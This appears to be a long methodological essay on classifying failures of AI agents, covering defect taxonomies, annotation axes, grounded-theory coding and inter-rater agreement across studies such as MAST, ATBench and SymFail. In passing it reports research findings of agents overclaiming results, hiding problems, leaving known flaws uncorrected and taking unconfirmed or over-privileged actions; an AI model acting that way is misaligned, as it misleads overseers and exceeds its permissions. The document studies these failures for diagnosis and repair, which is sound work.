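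The sufficient condition is that the types together cover every part of the process the team wants to draw conclusions about. Without a type for version-control mistakes, for example, the team could not tell from the counts that version control needs attention. Chillarege and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee full coverage in advance, so a team has to try the list on real defects and revise it. They also want each defect to fit only one type.

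For an agent taxonomy, the equivalent necessary condition would be that each category points to a part of the system that developers can change. "Step repetition" arguably doesn't meet this condition, because the part they would change depends on why the agent repeated the step. The agent may have lost its history, its instructions may not say when to stop, or a tool may never have confirmed that the step succeeded.

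Asking programmers at which stage a defect entered the product would be more direct, but Chillarege and colleagues count this question, "where injected?", among those that collect opinions, whereas "what was changed?" is about an event that has just taken place. Answers about the stage also depend on how one organisation divides up its work, so they are hard to compare across projects, and the question doesn't work when the process is poorly defined or changing. However, recording the change doesn't identify the weak stage by itself. Someone has to work out which types belong to which stages and adjust the expected counts for each organisation.

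*An Industrial Case Study of Implementing and Validating Defect Classification* (Freimut, Denger and Ketterer, 2005) describes a later scheme at Bosch that kept both questions. The researchers adapted ODC for the company's engine-control software because they found its types hard to apply to anything but code. The scheme first sorts defects by whether they came from the function specification or the code, then offers a separate list of correction types for each. The stage question was workable at Bosch because developers there already sorted defects this way. The researchers had planned a third option for defects in the underlying concept, but dropped it when interviews showed that such defects were hard to identify.

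To test reliability, the person responsible for the list of specification corrections reclassified 68 defects that developers had already fixed and classified. Kappa was 0.65, which Freimut and colleagues consider good. Knowing the fix therefore doesn't remove all disagreement, although this person was presumably working from the database entries and had not fixed the defects.

### Agent failures without a known fix

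ODC's main advantage depends on the programmer choosing the defect type after working out the correction. A reviewer usually reads an agent's trace before anyone has changed anything, so they can describe what went wrong but can only guess what will fix it.

A broader definition of a defect doesn't solve this. Chillarege's *ODC for Process Measurement, Analysis and Control* defines a defect as a necessary change, and counts it even if someone forgot to make it or lacked the resources. But somebody must still establish that the change is necessary. In the login run, changing either agent's instructions or the login error might be enough, so none of these changes is strictly necessary. A reviewer who has to pick one is giving the kind of opinion that ODC was meant to replace.

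Counting failures also differs from counting faults. Chillarege explains that several customers may report failures caused by the same fault, and that some of their calls require no change to the code. IBM's support staff therefore searched for known problems before opening a new investigation. Agent taxonomies usually count failed runs, so 20 login failures count as 20 even if adding one sentence to an error message would prevent them all. The largest category contains the most failed runs, but they may all need the same repair.

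Replaying a failed run can provide some of the missing evidence. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 220 failed runs with the software needed to repeat them. In one method, a language model proposes up to three suspect steps. The researchers then replay the run, alter the input at a suspect step to steer the agent away from the supposed mistake, and check whether the next three steps improve. They stop there because they found that even a good correction often fails to rescue a run whose problems lie in the system's design.

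Replay raised the share of correctly identified steps slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%. It tests whether an agent behaves better after a hint at one step, which doesn't show that a permanent change to its instructions would work.

A team could still use ODC's idea by recording the failure and the fix at different times. The reviewer would record an observable event, such as "request omitted the required format". After a repair, the developer would add what changed and whether similar runs then succeeded. The reviewer could enter a guess about the best fix in a separate field, provided that nobody counts it as a finding.

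### Separate axes

Recording the failure and the fix in separate fields is a simple case of using separate axes. Each axis covers one aspect of a failure and has its own list of categories, so reviewers never have to choose between a symptom and a cause. ODC also records a defect's type, severity and effect on the customer as separate attributes.

Patient-safety researchers have taken this approach with long and complicated incidents. In *Diagnostic error in the emergency department* (2019), Hussain, Cooper and colleagues coded 2,288 reports from hospitals in England and Wales. For each report, they recorded the type of diagnostic error, the incidents that led to it, other contributing factors such as tiredness or lack of skill, the outcome for the patient, and the severity of the harm.

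One report describes a patient whose leg was visibly shortened and rotated. Staff sent the patient to get moving again without ordering an X-ray, and only a later X-ray showed a hip fracture. With a single list of categories, one coder might choose "delayed diagnosis" and another "failure to order imaging". Coders can apply both labels if the two are on separate axes.

The separate answers also help in choosing repairs. Of the reports where staff had responded wrongly to a scan or test, 81% mentioned a mistake in interpreting images. Of those where staff had not assessed the patient sufficiently, 70% mentioned inadequate skill or knowledge. A count of delayed diagnoses alone would not have shown this difference.

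Reviewers who use axes still have to choose a main event. Failure to order imaging was the main contributing incident in 8% of reports (188). It also appeared in 364 of the 728 reports grouped under insufficient assessment. A hospital that looked only at the 8% would badly underestimate how often staff failed to order imaging.

Reports also sometimes lack the evidence needed to code an axis. Hussain and colleagues could assess the severity of harm in only 38% of the reports, so an axis for consequences needs an option such as "cannot tell". A second coder checked 10% of the reports, and kappa was 0.868, but this figure covers the whole scheme and doesn't show agreement on each axis.

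*ATBench* describes an unsafe run on three axes: the source of the risk, the failure mode and the resulting harm. It argues that flat lists overlap because they mix concepts from different levels. Annotators choose one label per axis. They label the source by the earliest factor that introduced the danger, the failure mode by the dominant unsafe behaviour, and the harm by the main consequence. The paper reports agreement for each axis.

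| Axis | Categories | Possible pairs to confuse | Average match with the audited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | 8 | 28 | 84.7% |
| Failure mode | 14 | 91 | 67.3% |
| Real-world harm | 10 | 45 | 84.7% |

The percentages are averages of how often the three students described earlier matched labels that the benchmark's reviewers had already checked. They don't measure how often the students agreed with one another. The longer list for failure mode makes lucky matches rarer, but this explains little of the gap. Correcting for chance would still give about 0.65 for failure mode and 0.83 for the other two axes, assuming guesses are spread evenly across the categories. A longer list also gives people more categories to confuse, which is probably a better explanation.

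The failure-mode axis still mixes causes ("flawed planning or reasoning"), behaviours ("unconfirmed or over-privileged action") and judgements about results ("inefficient or wasteful execution"). In one *ATBench* example, an agent chose a malicious tool. All four language models tested on it recognised that the run was unsafe, but none gave the official failure mode, "choosing malicious tools". They chose broader categories such as "unconfirmed or over-privileged action". Both labels arguably fit an agent that uses a malicious tool without asking.

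A team may get lower agreement on risk source with its own traces. The software that generated *ATBench*'s artificial runs first selected a risk and then planted it at a chosen point, while the source of a real failure is often less clear. Even with planted risks, the reviewers who checked the whole benchmark corrected 64 risk-source labels, almost as many as the 67 they corrected for failure mode.

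Labeling errors compound when axes are combined. If mismatches on the three axes were independent, a person would match all three labels on only about 48% of traces. The axes allow 1,120 combinations, more than twice the benchmark's 497 unsafe runs. Counts for a single axis are therefore much more reliable than counts for combinations.

Some taxonomies fix each failure pattern's place on every axis in advance, so the reviewer chooses only the pattern. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, studies agents that carry out a scientific project from the first hypothesis to the final report. It sorts 45 failure patterns by root cause and by the stage of research where each appears. A reviewer who chooses a pattern therefore also chooses its supposed cause. This is useful for organising a codebook, but it can't show when the same failure had different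 causes in different runs.

It can also make a theory about causes look like a result. Fei and colleagues trace most of the patterns to a missing "metacognitive loop", meaning that agents do not check their work and revise it when it fails the check. They attribute this to the underlying models because the patterns recurred in all eight systems they tested. But six of the eight ran different models in the same supporting software, Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one such program. The shared software or task instructions could also have contributed. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether changes outside the model would help.

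### Where in the run the failure belongs

An axis for where a run failed needs a rule for choosing which failure to record, because long runs often contain many. For *AgentRx*, annotators marked every failure in a run and then chose the critical one. They found 295 failures, almost seven per run, in 44 runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks. In 39 runs of a retail customer-service agent, they found only 52. The median run lengths were similar, at 33 and 36 steps, so the difference probably comes from the kind of task. This rule matters far more for the open-ended web tasks.

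The rule in *AgentRx* skips failures that the agent recovers from, so it can pick a different failure than a rule that looks for the first serious mistake. In one run, an earlier dataset had marked a failure that the directing agent then overcame by switching from a web-browsing agent to one that opens files. The run went permanently wrong later, when an agent made up a file or path. Repairing only the first mistake would have fixed something the agents could already handle.

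Chen and colleagues formally define their target as the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, although they also describe it as the step where the failure originates, which sounds like the first mistake. Their definition is close to the rule in *AgentRx*, but the two treat missed chances to recover differently. Suppose a research agent invents a fact, and two steps later a checking agent fails to notice. Chen and colleagues assign the failure to the checking agent, because the run could still have succeeded until that agent missed the error. Under the rule in *AgentRx*, the failure would probably be assigned to the step where the research agent invented the fact, since that is the earliest mistake from which the team did not recover.

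Two reviewers could therefore follow their own codebooks exactly and send developers to different agents. The better rule depends partly on the kind of repair a team wants to find. Assigning the failure to the checker makes sense if invented facts are hard to prevent and the checker exists to catch them. But it could also hide the fact that a research agent constantly makes things up, because every invented fact the checker misses would count against the checker.

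Inevitability is also a difficult standard to apply literally to language models. An agent could in principle correct itself at almost any point before the run ends, so hardly any earlier step would make failure certain. Reviewers therefore have to judge which recoveries they could reasonably have expected. The rule about checkers settles this only where an agent has an explicit duty to check, and it is unclear whether the supervisor in the login run had one.

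Before any discussion, the annotators in Chen and colleagues' study reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. Agreeing on the agent is easier because two people can blame the same agent for different messages. According to the paper, the team divided the traces evenly among the three annotators in that round, so it is unclear how many traces received more than one independent label.

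*AgentRx* reported a higher mean kappa, 0.89 for three annotators on 30 traces. Those traces came from the same three groups of runs that the researchers had used to develop the categories, so the annotators were working with familiar kinds of failure. The scores do not show which rule is easier to apply, because the same people did not apply both rules to the same traces.

Reviewers can't apply either rule well if the trace is incomplete. Chen and colleagues examined 184 failures in an earlier dataset that recorded what agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. They concluded that in at least 21% of cases, developers could not reliably say who was responsible for the failure. A category such as "information withholding" depends on what each agent knew, so reviewers can apply it only if the trace records each agent's inputs.

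### Failures that leave evidence

The AutoResearch study suggests another way to choose categories, based on the evidence each kind of failure leaves behind. Its agents produced code, data files and logs as well as a report. In one run, the report stated that a reduced neural network used about 596 picojoules of energy, while the agent's results file gave 1,191.4. Reviewers can confirm that discrepancy by comparing the two files. But to identify "frame-lock", where an agent stays within a narrow set of hypotheses, they have to decide which other ideas a good researcher would have considered.

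Fei and colleagues report that failures with concrete evidence were easier to judge, and they treat their figures for shallow reasoning as less certain. This is plausible, but they give no separate agreement scores for the two kinds of failure. Three experts labelled 50 runs and reached a kappa of 0.85 in the fifth round, after revising the taxonomy between rounds. If the experts labelled the same 50 runs each time, as the description suggests, some of that agreement came from having already discussed those runs.

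The closest published comparison used language models as reviewers. A model that could inspect all the files and run code reached a kappa of 0.75 against the human labels for individual patterns, while a model that read only the transcript in a single call reached 0.53. For the four broad groups of root causes, the scores were 0.83 and 0.62. Access to the files probably helped, but the higher-scoring model also followed a detailed procedure and had to redo analyses that failed automatic checks, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from file access.

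The study's counts offer an indirect test. For all 800 runs, the labels distinguish failures that the model reviewer presented as established from those it raised with some qualification. Adding up the published counts by root cause gives the following totals:

| Root-cause group | Established | Qualified | Share qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that do not match the evidence | 3,944 | 846 | 18% |
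| Shortcuts, overclaiming and hidden problems | 4,256 | 1,029 | 19% |
| Shallow reasoning and failure to adapt | 3,510 | 1,781 | 34% |
| Engineering faults | 1,002 | 856 | 46% |

Shallow reasoning was harder to establish than a mismatch between claims and evidence. But the reviewer qualified engineering faults most often, even though crashes and broken files leave plenty of evidence. This is probably because agents often recover from crashes, so a reviewer can confirm from the log that a crash happened but not that it mattered. These qualifications come from one model and don't measure disagreement between people, so they are only a rough guide to how consistently human reviewers would code the same failures.

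Patterns within the same group can also differ widely. The reviewer qualified 63% of its "frame-lock" findings but only 4% of its "uncorrected self-awareness" findings, which belong to the same group. The "uncorrected self-awareness" label applies when an agent identifies a serious flaw in its own work and then leaves the conclusion unchanged. A reviewer can check this by comparing the agent's self-review with its final report, even though the label sounds like a judgement about the agent's mind.

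A team can use the same approach with other categories. It could replace "frame-lock" with "the plan names only one hypothesis", which reviewers would probably apply more consistently. The new category would miss an agent that lists three hypotheses and then ignores two, and it would wrongly include simple tasks that needed only one. The team would have to try both versions on the same runs to see whether the extra agreement is worth those errors.

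## Deriving categories from failed runs

Many agent taxonomies grew out of grounded theory, a method that the sociologists Glaser and Strauss published in 1967. Researchers who use it label concrete incidents, group the labels into categories, and revise the categories as they read new cases, rather than starting from a list of expected failures.

### From traces to a draft list

The first step is to choose the traces. Cemri and colleagues used theoretical sampling, which means picking cases for differences that might matter instead of drawing them at random. They wanted systems that varied in purpose, organisation and implementation, and took more than 30 traces from each of five. They gave each system tasks typical of its intended use and avoided artificially hard ones. Despite the aim of variety, three of the five systems write software. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies,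 and HyperAgent imitates an engineering team. The other two were AppWorld and AG2, an agent-building framework that they tested on mathematics problems.

A varied sample helps uncover different kinds of failure, but the resulting counts don't show how common each kind is elsewhere. The source of the cases also limits which failures a team can find. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) combines research literature with 1,196 failure episodes that developers had reported or repaired in 229 public code repositories. A failure that nobody noticed would be missing from such reports, no matter how many a team read.

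Reviewers then do open coding, writing short free-form notes about what went wrong. For the login run, a reviewer might write "asks for credentials without format" beside the phone agent's message and "repeats login without new information" beside the retry. This lets the reviewer record the evidence before choosing between "information withholding" and "fail to ask for clarification".

A note is more useful later if it points back to the trace. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, built AutoTraceGT, a set of language-model agents that carries out the whole method. Each of its notes has a code of two to five words, the range of steps where the behaviour occurs, and a short quotation as evidence. A human team could copy this format in a spreadsheet.

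The reviewers then use constant comparison, checking each new note against the existing ones to decide whether it describes the same thing, a variant or something new. Grouping related notes into categories is often called axial coding, and the notes can be grouped by cause, condition or consequence. A team that groups some notes by cause and others by consequence will have overlapping categories in its first draft. Bai and colleagues separated such questions by organising their codes along four dimensions: the type of failure, the agent role that introduced it, the stage at which it entered, and its location in the code.

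AutoTraceGT also logs every category it adds, merges or splits. Such a log is worth keeping even if a team has to do it by hand, because when a reviewer later asks why two similar failures share a category, the team can look up the cases that led to the merger.

### When to stop reading

In grounded theory, analysis stops at saturation, the point when new cases no longer change the categories. Cemri and colleagues read traces until additional ones gave no new insights. Bai and colleagues used a stricter rule and stopped when two consecutive batches of 50 traces had produced no new codes. AutoTraceGT stops when the number of new categories stays below a set threshold for two rounds in a row.

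A numeric stopping rule lets the team estimate how many failures it might have missed. Suppose 3% of traces contain a failure that the list doesn't cover. The chance of reading 100 random traces without finding one is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. So 100 traces with nothing new suggest that uncovered failures affect no more than about 3% of runs. That limit applies only to runs like those in the sample, and it is slightly too low because the team stopped the first time it read 100 traces in a row with nothing new.

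Smaller samples are more likely to miss some kinds of failure. With 30 traces from one system, a failure that affects 5% of its runs has about a one in five chance of never appearing. A new system can also fail in ways that aren't on the list, even after traces from earlier systems have stopped adding categories.

Saturation depends on the reader as well as the traces. Someone who writes broad codes such as "poor communication" will soon stop finding anything new, because almost every later problem fits an existing code. AutoTraceGT has a similar bias by design. It merges a new category into an old one whenever it finds a compatible match, which partly explains why it adds fewer categories over time. Its repeated runs are better evidence than this slowdown. Three runs of the same configuration on separate sets of traces produced category lists that resembled one another more than they resembled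 lists from other datasets or models.

Testing a finished list of categories on later material is also useful. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* tested its codebook on 69 records from later studies. The results supported the codebook's coverage, but the paper doesn't treat them as proof of saturation in future settings.

### How MAST reached 14 failure modes

Cemri and colleagues took notes on more than 150 traces until they reached saturation, the point where the notes stopped producing new insights. They then grouped the notes into a first list of failure modes. Three reviewers separately labelled the same five traces, answering yes or no for every mode. Their kappa was only 0.24, so even experts who knew the material could not apply the list consistently. A team that stops at saturation can't assume that its reviewers will count failures the same way.

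The three reviewers discussed the five traces until they agreed on every mode in every trace, rewriting definitions and splitting, merging, adding and removing modes as they went. They then tested the revised list on five fresh traces, one from each system, because retesting on the old traces would partly have measured their memory of the discussion. Kappa rose to 0.92. It was 0.84 on a third set of five traces and 0.79 in a test on two systems that had not been used to develop the list, Magentic-One (on research questions that require tools) and OpenManus (on general-knowledge questions).

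The paper's kappa of 0.88 is exactly the mean of 0.92 and 0.84, the scores from the last two rounds, so it covers only ten traces. The introduction reports it for 15 labelled traces, the total for all three rounds, but the mean of all three scores would be 0.67. Leaving out the first round is reasonable because the team rewrote the list afterwards.

The list also kept changing, from 18 modes in the first round to 17 in the second and third and 14 in a fourth, which was presumably the test on unseen systems. The reviewers labelled 19 traces in all, so about four would remain for that last test. Five traces give each reviewer 70 yes/no decisions with 14 modes and 85 with 17.

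The last column below estimates how many of those decisions two reviewers disagreed on. The estimate assumes that each reviewer answered yes to one question in five, which is close to the average of three labels per trace in the April 2025 version of the study.

| Test | Traces | Modes on the list | Kappa | Estimated disagreements per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 5 | 18 | 0.24 | 22 of 90 |
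| Round two | 5 | 17 | 0.92 | 2 of 85 |
| Round three | 5 | 17 | 0.84 | 4 of 85 |
| Unseen systems | about 4 | 14 | 0.79 | 4 of 56 |

The improvement after round one is too large to come from a few lucky answers, though easier traces may have contributed. The drop from 0.92 to 0.84 is a difference of about two decisions and means very little. If the fourth round is the test on unseen systems, 0.79 is the only one of these scores that applies to the published list of 14.

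It is only partly clear what happened to the modes missing from MAST. *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?* (Pan, Cemri and colleagues, 2025), an earlier workshop paper, described 18 modes in four groups. MAST no longer includes one of those groups, "organizational breakdowns", whose modes may have been moved, merged or dropped.

Cemri and colleagues do explain why they dropped one category, inefficiency. They wanted the list to focus on whether agents complete their tasks correctly. In one AppWorld run, the supervisor needed the first ten songs of a playlist, and the Spotify agent fetched them one at a time over ten rounds of conversation, when a single request could have returned them all. The researchers often found such waste, and it sometimes raised cost or running time by a factor of ten or more. A team that pays for every call would probably want to restore this category.

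They also checked whether the modes overlapped by measuring how often they occurred together. Correlations between the three main groups were low, between 0.17 and 0.32, but some pairs of individual modes reached 0.63. A high correlation is a reason to reread the traces that carry both labels. The two definitions may cover the same behaviour, in which case merging them makes sense. But one failure may also lead to the other, as when lost conversation history causes repeated steps, and merging would hide that connection.

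### Would a newcomer agree?

The scores after round one show that three people who had rewritten the definitions together could apply them to new traces, but not that someone with only the codebook could. The reviewers had spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements, not counting labelling. They may have agreed on answers they never wrote down, such as whether a first rejected login counts as a failure. The last test used new systems but apparently the same reviewers.

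The sample is also too small to test every mode. The percentages in the April 2025 version fit a total of 601 labels on just over 200 traces, and a language model assigned most of the labels. Ten of these labels were "information withholding", a larger share than in the later data, and only one was "ignored other agent's input". If withholding occurs in 5% of traces, ten random traces will contain no case of it about 60% of the time. The three reviewers may therefore never have had to recognise withholding in rounds two and three, and may have agreed only that it was absent.

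The double coding in Lu and colleagues' microservice study was an even easier test, because the two coders already knew the material. It would have been a much harder test with reviewers who were new to the material.

Replacing one experienced annotator with a newcomer can sharply lower agreement. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), annotators judged whether messages expressed stigma about mental illness. Three experienced annotators reached an AC1 of 0.62 in the second round. In the third, two of them worked with a new annotator, and AC1 fell to 0.22. The new annotator's agreement with the other two was only 0.08 and 0.11.

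The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer therefore disagreed with each of them on more than a third of the items, probably mainly because the newcomer had a different threshold for what counts as stigma. One newcomer and a new set of items are too little evidence to estimate how much agreement usually drops, and judging stigma differs from reading an agent's trace. Still, an agent team could easily have the same problem with "no or incomplete verification" if its codebook doesn't define how much checking is enough.

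To test a codebook properly, a team should have at least two people who did not help write it label fresh traces without a briefing. Comparing the newcomers' labels with each other shows whether the text leads to consistent labels, and comparing them with the original reviewers' labels shows whether they are the intended ones. If the newcomers agree with each other but not with the original reviewers, the wording is clear enough but means something different from what those reviewers intended.

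This test needs extra cases of rare failure modes. The team can pick traces that it suspects show withholding and mix them with others that only look similar. The kappa won't be comparable with one from a random sample, but the newcomers will at least have to judge some real cases.

### Two people, two lists

MAST's reviewers tested an existing list. People can differ more when they create the lists themselves. In *Configuration Defects in Kubernetes*, Zhang, Paul and colleagues (2025) studied the settings files of Kubernetes, a tool that runs and coordinates large numbers of packaged programs. They collected 719 defects from 185 open-source projects. Two of the researchers separately reviewed the defects, using the reports, discussions and code changes, and each wrote a list of categories with short definitions.

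One author arrived at 20 categories and the other at 12. Eleven were on both lists, so the longer list contained all but one of the categories on the shorter one.

Zhang and colleagues attribute three of these ten differences to naming. For example, one author wrote "conditional operator" and the other "conditionals". The other seven came from overlapping definitions. One author had a category for "access control", which the team considered part of the broader category "security".

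When two people's categories differ only in name, they have grouped the same cases together and can simply choose a name. When the definitions overlap, they have to decide which cases belong together and at what level of detail. To tell which problem they have, it is safer to compare the cases each person filed under a category than to compare the names, because people can use the same name for different sets of cases.

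Both authors had tried to make the categories on their own lists mutually exclusive, but categories from different lists could still overlap because one person can divide defects into broad classes and another into narrow ones. In an agent taxonomy, one reviewer might use "poor communication" where another has separate categories for withholding information, failing to ask and ignoring a reply.

The last author settled all disagreements, and the study ended with 15 categories, some with subcategories. Kappa was 0.67, but that score measures agreement between the two authors in their original work and doesn't show how well a third person could apply the final 15. If a different author had settled the disagreements, the list might have been different, and neither list would necessarily be wrong.

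These defects were also relatively easy to categorise, because the authors could see how developers had fixed each one. Failed agent runs rarely come with a fix, so two lists derived from them independently could well differ more. A single reader can't discover such differences. In the study by Bai and colleagues, the first author did the open coding, organised the codes and refined the result. The study's agreement scores measure how consistently two people applied the categories, but a second person might have derived different ones.

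Researchers tested AutoTraceGT, which derives failure categories automatically, on three sets of agent runs for which human experts had already written categories. The runs involved simulated household tasks, research questions and online shopping. A language model matched the automated categories to the human ones. The automated lists covered roughly three-quarters of the human categories for household tasks and for research questions, and 91% for shopping. Of the automated categories, 60% for household tasks and 89% for shopping had a human counterpart.

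Some of the unmatched categories make useful distinctions. The human list for household tasks had labels for invalid and impossible actions but none for an agent that fails to act when it should. The human list for shopping tasks had a general category for inefficient plans, while AutoTraceGT had a separate category for agents that kept switching between turning pages and starting over without using what they had found. That is arguably a different problem from taking a long but steady route, and it probably needs a different fix.

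Independently developed lists match more closely on broad areas of failure than on specific categories. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes AdaMAST, another method for deriving categories automatically. A panel of language models applied AdaMAST's categories to 117 traces from TRAIL that experts had labelled using a separate list of 20 categories. After the researchers mapped the two lists, the panel's agreement with the experts on broad areas had a kappa of 0.725. This suggests that both lists identify similar broad areas, though a developer often needs the finer categories to choose a repair.

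It helps to have two people independently draft lists of categories from the same 30 or 40 traces, then compare the lists case by case. This takes longer than a joint session, but in a joint session the team often adopts the first category someone suggests and never learns that the failures could have been divided differently.

### Starting from a list of abilities

The alternative is to work from the top down. A team first lists the abilities that an agent needs and then defines the ways in which each could fail. Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, organise failures by ability. Their taxonomy has three groups:

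- action–plan failures
- monitoring failures
- outcome evaluation failures

Each type of failure corresponds to particular skills, such as tracking task state, following policies, correcting one's own mistakes or acting without being prompted. The researchers applied the taxonomy to around 10,000 traces from four benchmarks and seven models, and found that some failure patterns recurred across benchmarks and models.

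The main advantage of such a list is that every category refers to an ability, so the list is less likely to mix symptoms, causes and consequences. The categories also don't depend on the details of one system, which makes it easier to compare models across tasks. They are useful for training models too. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that agents need training with detailed feedback on individual steps, and a category such as "poor state-tracking" indicates what that feedback should address.

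An ability-based list might even remove the original disagreement about the login run, since both agents' omissions could count as a lack of proactivity, one of the skills in *TRACE*. Reviewers would probably agree more often on that label than on the two from MAST, but using it would have the same drawback as merging those two.

Lists of abilities can also miss failures that don't belong to a single agent. The four benchmarks in *TRACE* mainly test how one agent deals with users, tools and a simulated environment. The three groups in *TRACE* have no obvious place for a failed handover between two competent agents, or for a missing tool or an unreachable server. *AgentRx* has separate categories for circumstances like the last two.

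Some failures are hard to assign to a single ability. AutoTraceGT found runs in which an agent announced a change of plan and never carried it out. Such a case might fit the first group in *TRACE*, which covers plans and actions together. But if a list had separate entries for planning and execution, reviewers would have to choose one, although the plan may have been sound and the agent never attempted the action. MAST, which came from reading traces, has a mode called "reasoning-action mismatch" that fits well. That mode accounted for 14% of the labels in the April 2025 version, more than any other except step repetition.

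The categories can also assume a cause. If every category names an ability, every failure will seem to come from a weak ability. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the recurring patterns to poor agent capabilities, and that view has some support because the patterns recur across models. But an agent may skip a check because nobody told it to check, or because the program around it ended the run. Cemri and colleagues reduced some failures by changing a system's instructions and organisation while keeping the same model, so at least part of the cause lay outside the model's abilities.

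A team can also combine the two approaches. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examines sessions in which coding agents departed from what developers wanted. It derives categories for symptoms and causes through abductive coding, which means starting with provisional ideas and revising them when cases don't fit. It derives categories for outcomes and resolutions from the logical structure of an episode. This division is sensible because a team can list most possible outcomes in advance but would struggle to predict every symptom.

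Causes still weren't easy to identify, however. Two human annotators agreed on 78% of labels on average, but on only 65% for causes, the lowest figure of any axis. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement. A team that derives its symptoms from traces and its causes from a list of abilities should therefore expect to put most of its effort into the rules for causes.

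## Writing rules for boundary cases and settling disagreements

A team finds out which rules its codebook lacks when two reviewers label the same trace differently. If the reviewers settle that trace and write nothing down, they will have the same argument over the next similar one. A codebook entry therefore needs a definition and a place to record such decisions. The entry below, for a category called "repeated step", has five parts.

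| Part | Entry for "repeated step" |
|---|---|
| Definition | The agent performs an action again although the trace already shows that repeating it can't help, because the action has succeeded or because the reason it failed has not changed. |
| Required evidence | The step numbers of the original action and the repeat, and a quotation from between them showing that the action had succeeded or could not succeed. |
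| Include | The same tool call with the same inputs. A reworded request for information the agent already has. A second final answer with no new work since the first. |
| Exclude | One retry after an error that may be temporary, such as a timeout. A retry with new inputs or new evidence. Repetition that the task calls for, such as checking a price every hour. |
| Near miss | An agent fetches ten songs with ten separate requests. This is wasteful, but each request returns a new song, so the agent repeats nothing. |

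Several lines adapt conditions from *Repair or Resample?*, which used software to flag possible repetition when an action matched an earlier one, when the agent retried without new inputs or evidence, or when it gave another final answer with no progress in between. A language model then confirmed or rejected each flag. This check makes sense because an agent can have a good reason to do the same thing twice.

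Suppose a travel agent books the same flight twice. If a confirmation arrived after the first booking, the reviewer can quote it and the run qualifies, regardless of why the agent forgot. If no confirmation arrived, the agent was trying to finish a booking that looked unfinished, so the label doesn't apply and the developer should look at the booking tool instead. The login run probably doesn't qualify either. The team retried only once, so a reviewer would need to find a line showing that the first attempt could never have worked, such as an error message about the username's format.

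The line on required evidence matters because an instruction to stick to the facts is often too weak without it. In *Validating the Danish adaptation of the World Health Organization's International Classification*, Mikkelsen, Thommesen and Andersen (2013) asked 33 hospital safety managers to classify 58 incident reports using only what each report described. One report described little more than a failure to order a chest X-ray that the patient should have had. The managers gave it 11 different incident types between them, four of which the researchers thought were justified. Agreement rose by 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words in a report, presumably because longer reports left less to guess.

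An agent trace contains so much text that two reviewers can base their labels on different passages. Comparing the passages they quoted shows whether this happened. If one reviewer overlooked a passage, pointing it out may settle the disagreement. If both quoted the same line but drew different conclusions from it, the codebook needs a rule.

### Repetition or an unresolved condition

The best evidence on how hard repetition is to label comes from SymFail, the set of 536 failed runs that *Repair or Resample?* used to test repairs. It contains every failed run from three multi-agent systems that each attempted 200 web tasks, such as finding information or changing something on a site.

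Three annotators with a background in software engineering independently labelled every run, using the four categories condensed from MAST. For each run, they recorded all the categories that applied, a primary category, the earliest step where a correction was possible, their evidence and their reasons. The table shows how well they agreed on whether each category was present.

| SymFail category | MAST failure modes it came from | Kappa | Runs on which all three agreed |
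|---|---|---|---|
| Task-constraint violation | Disobey task specification | 0.70 | 91% |
| Repeated or stalled progress | Step repetition; unaware of termination conditions | 0.37 | 69% |
| Unresolved runtime condition | Fail to ask for clarification; task derailment (extended to cover execution and context failures) | 0.72 | 79% |
| Plan–action–outcome inconsistency | Reasoning-action mismatch | 0.69 | 83% |

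Kappa was 0.37 for "repeated or stalled progress", seemingly because the reviewers had different ideas of what repetition is. Rarity doesn't explain the low agreement. The published figures imply that the average reviewer applied the label to about 21% of runs. Answers on task constraints were even more lopsided, with about 89% yes, and kappa was still 0.70.

The kappa of 0.62 for the primary category doesn't seem to fit the study's other figures. Pairs of reviewers chose the same primary category 90% of the time, and in the final labels no category is primary in more than 38% of runs. If the reviewers' own choices were spread in a similar way, 90% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.86. For kappa to be 0.62, one category would have to account for roughly 85% of their choices, and too few labels were later corrected to get from that distribution to the final one. When checked the same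 way, the scores for the separate categories are consistent with the other figures.

The study gives a decision rule for separating repetition from an unresolved condition. "Repeated or stalled progress" applies only if the agent does the same or an equivalent thing again after the trace has established that its current plan cannot succeed. The label does not cover a first failed action, one justified retry, a retry with new parameters or evidence, or a real refinement of the approach. If something remains unresolved and the agent doesn't repeat itself, the label is "unresolved runtime condition".

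Suppose a web agent gets an "access denied" message and writes its answer anyway. This is an unresolved condition under the rule. If the agent instead requests the same page five times and gets the same message each time, the repetition label also applies, and a reviewer can use both. The rule doesn't cover which label should be primary, and the annotation guide sets no order of priority, so reviewers could still disagree about that.

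Reviewers could also disagree about when the trace has "established" that a plan can't succeed. One reviewer might accept a single "access denied" message as proof, while another waits for the third. A team could fix this by listing which errors count as final the first time they appear, such as a missing permission, and which the agent should retry once, such as a timeout.

The word "stalled" is also a problem, because an agent can stall without repeating anything, for example by opening one irrelevant page after another. The category's name suggests that this counts, but the rule requires repetition. If no error or missing information is holding the agent up, the other category doesn't fit either.

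The study gives the low agreement as the reason for the rule but reports no new round of labelling to test it. The rule is a sensible starting point, though nobody has yet shown that it raises agreement. A team could test this by collecting fresh runs with plenty of retries and having two reviewers label them with the rule and another two without it.

### Merging two categories

When a rule doesn't help, a team can merge the two categories. Suppose reviewers A and B each give one of three labels to 100 traces:

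| | B chose X | B chose Y | B chose Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chose X | 30 | 5 | 3 |
| A chose Y | 5 | 30 | 2 |
| A chose Z | 2 | 3 | 20 |

The reviewers agree on 80 traces, and kappa is 0.70. Merging X and Y removes the ten disagreements between those categories and raises kappa to 0.73. Merging X and Z instead removes five disagreements but lowers kappa to 0.68.

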